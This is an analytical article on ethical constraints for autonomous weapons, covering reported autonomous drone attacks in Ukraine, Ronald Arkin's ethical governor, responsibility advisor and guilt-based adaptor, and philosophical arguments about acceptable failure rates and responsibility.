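# Ethical constraints on military robots: restraint or rationalisation?

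## What an ethical constraint on a military robot is, and what is in dispute

An ethical constraint on a military robot is a stated limit on when a weapon that picks its own targets may use force. Engineers have proposed writing such limits into the weapon's software, armed forces write them into launch crews' procedures, and governments put them into law, policy and contracts. Their stated purpose is to keep the weapon within the laws of war.

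Defenders of ethical constraints argue that a robot bound by rules can spare civilians whom an exhausted or vengeful soldier would have killed. Some critics answer that nobody can write the rules well enough for them to work. Others make the more damaging charge that the rules mostly help people feel better about automated killing and so lead to more of it.

### Which weapons are autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Remotely piloted drones, however advanced, are not autonomous weapons. The pilot of an MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, watches video from the aircraft and decides whether to fire. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, imagines an outwardly identical Reaper with software that lets it fly off after activation, search for a particular person or group and fire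 its missiles. This version would be an autonomous weapon. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. More than two dozen militaries have close-in weapon systems, the guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Normally an operator picks the targets. When too many missiles arrive at once, the operator can turn on an automatic mode in which the computer aims and fires, and can stop it with an override switch. Israel's Harpy, a missile that circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, is arguably autonomous too. Horowitz does not count the AMRAAM air-to-air missile as autonomous, because a pilot has decided what to shoot at before the missile is launched and finds the target by radar. The US Department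 of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.

The boundaries of the category remain disputed. Horowitz notes that if homing in on something counts as selecting it, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. In July 2026, Tan was still complaining in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that no one could agree on what the term means. Government experts have narrowed the disagreement through meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss such arms. Their draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system can still fit this description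 if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance.

A United Nations transcript of the group's 2026 talks gives a more precise test. A weapon still counts as autonomous if the soldiers planning an attack give it a category of targets, rather than a particular enemy formation, and the weapon works out which objects in that category to attack. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that selection also separates these weapons from decision-support software, which informs a person's choice of target but leaves the choice to them.

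### How far autonomous attack has gone in use

Defensive guns have had automatic modes for decades, but attacks by machines that search for targets on land are much newer, and there is little public evidence of them. In early 2025 Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's military technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield there. Both armies were using a more limited technology at scale, in which an operator chose a target and machine vision locked onto it for the final stage of the attack, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry is still investing in that kind of guidance. In September 2026 it ran a large trial of drones that home in on moving ground targets so that it could buy the best ones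 quickly, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026).

Two reports from 2026 go beyond this. New Scientist published the earlier one on 10 June, a date that the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) confirms. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, speaking at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, he said that about two years earlier ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a stretch of front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they went into a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their recognition software picked up. He said operators could neither see video nor intervene. Crews then sent piloted drones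 to look at the result, which Kokhanovskyy put at a couple of dead soldiers and one truck.

By Kokhanovskyy's account, his company had built a mode of attack that did without a communications link. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". Some retellings suggest instead that the drones lost contact and carried on. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes them as "cut off from their communications link", while Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the swarm cut the link itself.

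Very little of this is confirmed. The claim is technically plausible, but it rests on the word of one man, who sells drones. No footage of the attack exists, according to Главком, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The deaths were inferred from what the piloted drones found afterwards, in a place where many other weapons were killing people. УНІАН's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* relays caveats from the technology site Ars Technica, which qualified the story with "if true" and added that nobody knows how well the drones chose their targets compared with human pilots.

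The second case is better documented, though mostly by one side of the war. On 6 July 2026, Russian Molniya drones, which are mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft, attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts concluded that no one was steering the drones, and Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation gives their reasons. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and about six flew together without sending out any radio signals. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code that listed the kinds of object it was to attack.

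Human operators had chosen the petrol station, and the software was to pick the final target there. Its developers had trained it to recognise objects such as propane tanks. Before it could do so, the aircraft failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Bondar called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

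Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins, but they were in the wreckage of two other drones. The newspaper did not show the remains of the drone that killed. Its missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was flying it at the end. Evidence that it was choosing a target, and not just flying to a fixed point, would have to come from its code, and the public has only the word of Ukrainian officials and experts about that. The label is also open to argument. If the target was "propane tanks", the drone was picking from a category and meets the UN experts' test. A defender of the weapon could reply that people chose the target, the petrol station, and the software only refined the aim.

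Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that Kyiv had also tested a fully autonomous system of its own, against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Meduza, there were no known deaths from those tests. The account in Tom's Hardware also mentions Ukrainian quadcopters killing Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024, but the wording leaves it unclear whether Fedorov said so. If he did, his statement would lend some support to Kokhanovskyy's story, since he ran the defence ministry.

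### The duties behind the constraints

The laws of war already apply to all these weapons, although states have not agreed on a treaty specific to them. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so a gunner may fire at a tank but not at the civilian bus behind it. Proportionality bans an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive against the expected military advantage. A commander may not, for example, flatten an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians, such as bombing an arms factory at night, after the workers have gone home.

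Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its troops may use force in a given operation, such as an order to hold fire unless fired upon. They can be stricter than the law but cannot lawfully be looser.

Some of these constraints are far easier to give to a machine than others. To obey an order not to fire outside a marked area, a robot only has to check coordinates. Proportionality requires weighing two unlike things, expected deaths and expected military advantage, in circumstances that change by the minute. Horowitz notes that the Harpy missile will destroy its target radar whether the radar is on a military base or on the roof of a school. The missile may be very good at recognising a lawful type of target, but it cannot take the school into account.

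### Where a constraint can sit

Some constraints are built into the weapon's software. The best-known design is the ethical governor, proposed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, which checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks those that fail. Other constraints are procedures that the crew follows. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st separate unmanned systems regiment told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control and does not use drones that select and strike targets by themselves. Laws, policies and contracts can also constrain the institution that uses the weapon. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and a software supplier's contract could forbid the customer to let the product fire without a person's approval.

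The location matters because each kind of limit fails differently. Software goes wherever the weapon goes and needs no radio link, but it can act only on what the sensors detect, and whoever holds the code can change it. Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal that militaries set rules for equipment as though it would stay the same for its whole service life, when an update a week later may greatly expand what it can do. An operator's approval requires a working link and enough time to think, and Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters allowed for neither. A ministry's ban works only if people obey it when unsupervised.

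### Two claims about what constraints do

The restraint claim is that constraints prevent harm to people near a target. The rationalisation claim is that they mainly make people willing to build, fund, use or tolerate the weapons.

Whether an ethical constraint reduces harm depends on what the constrained robot is compared with. A robot with a rule against firing near hospitals will probably do less harm than the same robot without the rule, and few critics would deny it. Arkin's argument, as Horowitz reports it, instead compares the robot with human soldiers who kill unnecessarily out of rage, revenge or fatigue. Critics usually compare it with a case in which nobody attacks, because no one would have approved the mission without the reassurance that the rules gave.

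Suppose a rule cuts civilian deaths per attack by a third, and ministers, reassured by it, approve twice as many attacks. Total deaths then rise by a third, because there are twice as many attacks and each kills two thirds as many civilians on average. In general, a rule that cuts the harm per attack by a share *r* reduces total harm only if the number of attacks grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *r*), which is 1.5 for a cut of one third. This calculation is too simple, since the extra robot attacks may replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. But it shows that both claims can be true of the same rule, which can save lives in each attack and also lead to more attacks. The two sides conflict only over which effect is larger, and they do so because the rationalisation claim includes the word "mainly".

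A limit is effective if it changes what would otherwise have been done. Many stated limits only describe or approve what would have been done anyway. According to the Ukrainian account, the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had a list of object types in its code. The drone's makers could truthfully call that list a limit on what it attacks, but the list would not have stopped it from attacking anything they wanted to hit.

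Ukraine's ban is a more serious candidate. Kokhanovskyy said it was the reason no one took his "Terminator" drones beyond a single test. He has an interest in saying so. According to 24 Канал's *Автономный украинский дрон тайно уничтожал российских солдат*, he now works on interceptors for which the rules still require a person to confirm the attack, and he told journalists he would very much like fully autonomous use. Ars Technica saw other reasons to stop at one test, including the danger of hitting civilians or friendly troops. If Fedorov is right about Crimea, the ban also hasn't completely stopped Ukrainians from using autonomous attack. Most likely, it slowed the spread of such weapons but did not prevent trials of them.

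The same ban also reassures people. It allows a Ukrainian officer to tell a foreign magazine that his country takes great care to avoid civilian deaths, and it lets Kyiv support UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force while its engineers work on drones that could use force without human involvement. This is legitimation, which means making a practice acceptable to those who carry it out, fund it or judge it. Legitimation can be warranted, since people have good reason to be reassured by a rule that does what its authors promise. It becomes rationalisation when the justification serves to make a course already chosen feel or look right, regardless of the rule's effect in the field.

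For that reason, the motive behind a rule does not show what effect it has. Kyiv may have adopted its ban out of respect for humanitarian law, to keep the goodwill of its allies, or both, but either way quadcopters kept in the warehouse kill no one. A sincere engineer can write a check that never blocks a shot. A government's motives, whether cover or good intentions, are therefore weak evidence of whether its rule restrains anything. Testing that would take a record of attacks that the rule stopped someone from making and a record of attacks that went ahead because the rule existed. Kokhanovskyy says Ukrainian officials are already talking to manufacturers about relaxing the ban.

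## How an ethical governor would restrain a weapon

### Arkin's case against the human soldier

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, notes that some soldiers commit atrocities, partly because they are frightened, angry or trying to stay alive. A robot has no fear or anger and no need to survive. Arkin argues that if it also followed the laws of war, it could kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced.

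The most important point here is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming fast has a second or two to decide whether it holds a bomber or a family, and he may die if he waits. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, note that soldiers commonly plead self-defence after killing civilians. A robot could wait for the car to stop, and if it waited too long the army would lose a machine. Arkin and his colleagues concede that nothing guarantees a military robot would be built this way, though they contend that an ethical one must be. An army may still want an expensive aircraft to protect itself.

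Arkin also expects robots to have more information than soldiers do. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) cite faster processing, a wider range of sensors and networks that pool data from many vantage points.

Arkin, quoted in course slides from Tufts University, says he does not expect an unmanned system to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". He argues that it only has to do better than people. Robots already beat us at chess, he writes, and he asks whether it is hard to believe that they could "treat us more humanely in the battlefield than we do each other". He has nonetheless supported a moratorium on such weapons.

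For evidence about soldiers, Arkin relies on a survey that the US Army ran in Iraq in 2006 at the request of the commanding general there. The Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between late August and early October. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, this was the team's fourth study and the first to examine ethical conduct, which commanders had asked about to improve training.

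The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reports that only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. It also reports that more than a third of the troops would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and that one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property. HuffPost reports that fewer than half of the marines, and only a little more than half of the soldiers, would report a unit member for killing or wounding an innocent civilian.

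Misconduct rose with stress, as expected from Arkin's argument. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a non-combatant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

The survey is good evidence that many soldiers held attitudes that endangered civilians, but much weaker evidence of how often they acted on them. The team chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the percentages do not describe the whole force, but people also tend to under-report their own offences, even anonymously. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, one official insisted that troops with such thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had. That figure combines property damage with mistreatment of people, so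 it does not give the rate of unlawful killing that a robot would have to improve on.

Human conduct can also improve. After unit leaders in Iraq ran battlefield ethics training, the share of soldiers who reported unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6 per cent (54 of 397) to 5.0 per cent (21 of 421). The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. These are self-reports too, and soldiers who have just taken a course know which answers are expected. Still, a fair test of Arkin's claim would compare the robot with well-trained soldiers as well as the angriest ones.

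### From a proposed shot to permission

Arkin's governor takes its name from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the software that decides what the robot will do next and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin and his collaborators describe it as a "bolt-on" component. It does not plan missions or look for targets.

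In their notation, the robot's controller proposes a response ρ to its situation. If ρ belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor must replace it with an acceptable alternative or with ∅, the null response, in which case the robot does not fire. The software then shows the operator which rule prohibited the original response.

Each rule is a record with several fields. One field marks it as a prohibition or an obligation, and another gives its origin, either the laws of war or the rules of engagement for the mission. A short description and a full one are included for human readers. A status field switches the rule on or off. A classification, such as proportionality or military necessity, determines the order in which the software processes the rules. The last field holds the logical form, the only part the computer uses for logical inference. The rule that protects cultural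 property has the logical form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", so the prohibition applies if both statements are true.

Rules drawn from the laws of war stay in long-term memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two people's permission. Rules of engagement go into short-term memory because they differ with each operation.

The governor applies the rules to facts supplied by a module called the evidence generator. Each time the controller proposes an action, this module turns sensor data, mission settings and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone", meaning the area where the mission permits attacks.

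The robot's perception software must label each potential target with a class, such as combatant, and a certainty value λ. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ for each class. If the threshold for combatants is 0.95 and the software reports a combatant with a certainty of 0.90, the robot may not fire, but it may fly closer for a better look. This requires software that can tell combatants from civilians and measure the certainty of its labels. Arkin and colleagues admitted that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote, but they assumed that it would become possible.

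With the facts in hand, the governor works through its tests in a fixed order:

1. It considers lethal force only while the robot is authorised to use it, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. It compares the certainty value with the threshold. If the certainty is too low, the robot holds fire.
3. It tests the prohibitions, and a single one that applies is enough to block the shot. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the software reclassifies it as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
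4. It tests the obligations. At least one must apply, or the robot holds fire.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. If it finds none, the robot holds fire.

The fourth test narrows what the robot can do, although an obligation to kill may seem odd in a system of restraint. A soldier may shoot any lawful target that his orders allow, but Arkin's robot may shoot only if an order for this mission requires it to, so its default is to do nothing. The requirement also leaves a record, since somebody wrote the order. But it removes a kind of mercy. A soldier can let a lawful target go because the man looks lost or very young, and the governor has no test for that unless someone has written one.

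### How much civilian harm the governor allows

The fifth test is a proxy for proportionality. The governor picks the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It goes through every release position from which that weapon would succeed and discards any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the sum of deaths and structural damage, which the designers call "carnage", and it keeps the position with the lowest figure. Then it checks whether that figure is acceptable given the target's importance. If so, the search ends; otherwise, the governor repeats the process with the next most effective weapon.

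What counts as acceptable depends on a table that sets collateral damage against the military necessity of the target, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prototype used these values:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
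| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The table's values are hypothetical, and the designers did not present them as an interpretation of the law. At level 5, the table permits every category of civilian harm, so only the prohibitions limit attacks on the most important targets. The governor cannot determine a target's importance, so a person must supply the level, and raising it by one or two can turn a forbidden attack into a permitted one.

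Arkin bases the order of the search on what the political philosopher Michael Walzer called double intention. Under this principle, an attacker must not intend to kill civilians and must also try to reduce their deaths, even at some disadvantage to himself. The governor's search meets this requirement only in part, because it finds the least harmful position for the most effective acceptable weapon without checking whether a weaker weapon would kill fewer people.

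### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's team built the prototype in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. Their simulated drone flew a fixed route with orders to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. It carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 guided bombs. The targets had a military necessity of 2. The team set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to restrain. They wrote that the controller in a deployed system would probably have its own ethical limits.

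In one scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery within a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator reports that the software has identified the target, which is inside the kill zone and close to a cultural landmark. Because the landmark triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property, the governor blocks the attack before estimating how many people a bomb would kill, and tells the commander why.

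The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 decision by the US military not to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated governor made the same decision, which is a sensible first check on the software but no evidence that it would outperform people. The result also depended on the cemetery being on the drone's map. If it had been left out, the statement about the landmark would have been false and the prohibition would not have applied. So although the system holds fire when a target is doubtful, it is more likely to shoot when its map is missing a landmark.

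The other scenario is harder. An enemy convoy has stopped in the second kill zone with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy itself breaks no prohibition, and an obligation applies: "Enemy convoys must be engaged". So the governor goes on to the search, using invented figures for each weapon:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying a convoy of 2–4 vehicles | Structural damage radius | Combatant casualty radius | Non-combatant casualty radius |
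|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 0.5 ft | 1 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 10 ft | 20 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 500 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft |

The governor tests the bomb first because it is the most effective weapon. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, and those that would damage the flats, because a target of this importance does not justify so many deaths. When it finds a position that would leave both buildings undamaged, it permits the drone to attack. Anyone in the taxi may die. The designers say so openly and present the outcome as the ethical one because the governor has avoided the crowded building and kept the expected deaths low.

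The governor reached that result by testing the two buildings only against the bomb's structural damage radius of 500 feet. The same table gives a radius of 2,000 feet for non-combatant casualties. A bomb that fell 600 feet from the hospital would pass the test, even though the patients would be well within the casualty radius. Walls might protect them, but the scenario makes no allowance for walls. It treats the hospital and the flats as structures to keep intact and counts only the taxi's occupants as people at risk.

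The example shows how a governor can follow its rules exactly and still permit something those rules seem meant to prevent. Somebody had to decide that "damage to the hospital" meant damage to the building, and the software applied that decision without error. Because every figure is hypothetical, we can't use the example to predict what a real GBU-12 would do to a real hospital.

A Hellfire, with a casualty radius of 20 feet, might have spared the taxi. The missile had only a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, so a commander could reasonably prefer the bomb. But the governor never compared the two, because it stopped searching once it found an acceptable release position for the bomb.

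### Making someone answer for the mission

The governor cannot be held responsible for a death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot, and that using such a robot is therefore unethical. Arkin responds with a second component, the responsibility advisor, which requires people to accept responsibility explicitly before the robot is deployed.

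Arkin and colleagues describe five steps. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their last training, and a server checks them. The operator then selects a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. The advisor displays the mission's obligations to use force one at a time, in plain language and alongside news reports of similar cases, and the operator must accept each one. Next, the advisor shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

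This scheme makes operators responsible, along with whoever writes the robot's rules of engagement and whoever translates those rules into code. In the convoy scenario, for example, whoever coded the rules would have to answer for the hospital test.

The advisor also handles overrides. An operator who thinks the governor is wrong to fire can stop it at once from the console. To make the robot fire against the governor's ruling, two authorised people, ideally the operator and a direct superior, must each send a separate command. The operator must also read an explanation of each rule the shot would break and tick it off, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped a message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. He and his co-authors also considered leaving out the override that permits firing, so that the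 system "can only err on the side of not firing".

Both overrides reverse the governor's ruling, using a logical operation called exclusive-or, so an override forbids a shot the governor permits and permits one it forbids. This is risky because the ruling can change while an override is active. If an operator uses an override to stop a shot and the governor then changes its own ruling to "do not fire", the override would reverse that ruling and permit the shot. A working version would have to cancel the override whenever the ruling changed, or require the second person's approval again.

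To test the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user on two missions. One was the Taliban funeral, and the other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew fires on three men planting a bomb, killing two, and the pilot is then told to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the right rules in both cases, including the rules on prisoners in the Apache case. The test did not show whether operators who read the rules would behave any better. The team said it would compare advised and unadvised users in further experiments, but reported no results from them.

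### A guilt score that disarms the robot

Arkin's third component, the ethical adaptor, acts after a shot has gone wrong, whereas the governor acts before one. The adaptor keeps a number called "guilt", which rises when the robot does more damage than it forecast or when its operators criticise it. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a set maximum, it loses them all and can only watch and report.

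The word is a label for a variable, and Arkin and colleagues are careful to say that the robot feels nothing. They adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation:

guilt = *a* × (β − θ), where β = Σ σₖβₖ + τ

Each βₖ measures one kind of harm, and σₖ is its weight. The term τ stands for criticism from operators and is unrelated to the governor's certainty threshold, while θ is a starting threshold for the robot. The factor *a* shrinks as the mission's military necessity increases, from 1 for low to 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

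In the demonstration, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit after forecasting no harm to civilians. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The weights are 1 for each civilian casualty, 50 for civilian casualties beyond what the target justified and 25 for excess structural damage. Harm to friendly troops has an infinite weight, so one such casualty would disarm the robot at once. There were none. Leaving out τ and θ, the calculation is:

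0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That is enough to switch off the bombs. The helicopter continues with its Hellfire missiles, but a second attack kills more civilians than forecast and raises its guilt to the maximum of 100. All its weapons then shut down until it returns for a review or an operator overrides the adaptor. Guilt never falls during a mission.

The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from harm beyond what the target justified. If the robot had forecast both the deaths and the damage to the building, and the target had justified them, its guilt score would have risen by only 1.5 points. The adaptor is therefore much more a check on bad forecasting than on killing. That is useful, because a robot whose forecasts keep failing should not go on dropping bombs, but the name "guilt" suggests something broader. The same attack would score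 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance, so the robot keeps its weapons longest on the missions that matter most to commanders.

The designers chose all these weights arbitrarily and called them placeholders. The adaptor also depends on someone finding the bodies. In the simulation, troops happened to be nearby. A drone far behind enemy lines might have only its own cameras, which could not see civilians under a collapsed roof, so their deaths would add nothing to its score.

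### What the team tested

The published demonstrations of all three components were simulations. They showed that the software could apply a written rule when it had the right facts, compare release positions and switch off weapons as a number rose. This was useful because it turned a philosophical proposal into a program that others could inspect and criticise. Many critics doubt that such a program could ever cope with a real battlefield.

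The demonstrations were simulations, with no real sensors, aircraft or weapons. The simulation supplied the identity of the targets, though identifying them would be the hardest part in practice. Nobody compared the governor with soldiers facing the same choices, so Arkin's central claim, that a robot could behave better than soldiers do, went untested. The part of the adaptor meant to learn from a mission after the robot's return had not been built. *Moral Emotions for Robots* also reports only simulation results for the adaptor.

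The US Army Research Office paid for the work, and Arkin delivered the final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), in September 2009. He did not know whether the Pentagon would use any of it. He told Hyman that one hands in such a project and gets "little or no feedback". He told Weng in an interview that his laboratory had developed a version of the governor for health care.

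Arkin, Wagner and colleagues reuse the convoy scene, with its hospital, flats and taxi, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper from 2024 or later, to illustrate a way of testing autonomous weapons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the paper, and two of its four authors work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The paper proposes simulating many variations of a mission and giving the weapon a score. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean that it exceeds that minimum. Letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as an "A" for double intention. This would test a weapon on more than two hand-picked scenes, but the scores would still come from simulations, and the paper does not report any scores.

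## The moral case for imposing imperfect constraints

Arkin's governor needs software that can reliably tell combatants from civilians. Other writers argue that a constraint can be worth imposing even if it sometimes fails or covers only a few of the judgements a soldier has to make.

### How often a weapon may fail

Engineers do not build bridges to survive every possible flood, and we do not blame them for it. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, extend this reasoning to autonomous weapons. They use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a system ought to be. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge falls, and so is a driver who brings it down by taking a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge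 would have done more good elsewhere.

A single failure does not always show whether a product is reliable enough. Mefloquine, a malaria drug, makes some patients hallucinate, and a regulator can judge it only by knowing how many people took it and how many hallucinated. Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to killer robots. A robot might attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If that rate met the tolerance level, and everyone had built and used the robot properly, nobody would be to blame for the civilian's death, though someone might owe compensation.

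They do not accept that a robot's autonomy excuses the people who deploy it. An adult who arms a child soldier is responsible for what the child does, and they hold commanders and politicians to the same standard. This leaves a smaller gap in responsibility, covering only the failures that a careful army could not reasonably have prevented.

The bridge comparison has an obvious weakness. Drivers choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, whereas civilians in an enemy country never agreed to live under armed robots. To show that the risk could still be fair, Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose between several policies:

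| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it exposes a million people to five times the risk they faced before. Lenman objects because he thinks anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. Policy G also distributes risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. Policy H would be fairer still if it were available.

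Simpson and Müller argue that killer robots resemble G. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. People may impose a risk on others without their consent if each of those others could reasonably accept it.
2. For enemy civilians, the right baseline is *r*₁, their risk of unjust death at the hands of an all-human force.
3. If their risk from a force with robots, *r*₂, is lower than *r*₁, they gain from the change.
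4. The attacker's soldiers gain more, since they leave the battlefield, but no available policy would share the gain equally.

So the robots impose risk fairly if *r*₂ is below *r*₁ and as low as technology allows. Simpson and Müller think some robots will meet both conditions. They expect this to happen first in places with few civilians, such as the air or the deep sea, and later against armoured vehicles, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

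The third step is less secure than it looks, because the average risk can fall without falling for each person. One of their examples is a robot that hunts the pick-up trucks on which Islamic State mounted machine guns. Suppose it halved civilian deaths overall but often mistook a load of irrigation pipes for a gun. Farmers would be in more danger than before, and the robot would resemble policy F. Lenman's principle would require a regulator to check the risk to farmers separately.

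The risks would also be hard to measure. Nobody has a good figure for *r*₁, and rare errors take many trials to find. If a robot made no mistakes in 300 independent test attacks, its testers could be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate was below about 1 per cent, and only under conditions like those of the test. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* faults critics of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. The same criticism applies to anyone who claims to know that *r*₂ is lower.

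*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of combat better than people do. Others say that killing by machine shows a special disrespect for the victim. Simpson and Müller reply that the horror people feel at this will probably fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-service checkouts, and that they see no good reason to object if it does. This is an odd reply to critics who fear that people will get used to automated killing. People have grown used to bad practices as well as good ones, so even if the horror faded, that would not show it was mistaken.

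### Saving lives or keeping someone to blame

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman hold that nobody should give up a reduction in harm so that a human can be held to blame. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in a campaign and robots would kill five, but no court could convict anyone for the five deaths. Insisting on soldiers would then lead to five more deaths for the sake of possible trials.

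Cantrell's *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) reports that Bonnie Docherty, who advocates a ban, thinks it neither fair nor legally viable to hold a commander or operator responsible in such cases. Her objection matters even to someone who cares only about the death toll, because the prospect of a trial can make commanders and manufacturers more careful. Without it, the five deaths might become eight or twelve. Simpson and Müller concede something close to this in a footnote, where they say that a law making someone liable for every failure might do much to reduce unjust deaths, even if morality tolerates some failures. So we may not have to choose between reducing deaths and having someone to hold liable.

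Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, expects robots to make war crimes easier to prosecute, because they can record their orders and everything they do. These records would help a prosecutor only if the army that owned the robot handed them over. Müller also wants the law to make it a war crime to manufacture robots that fall short of the required standards.

### Gains that depend on a better weapon

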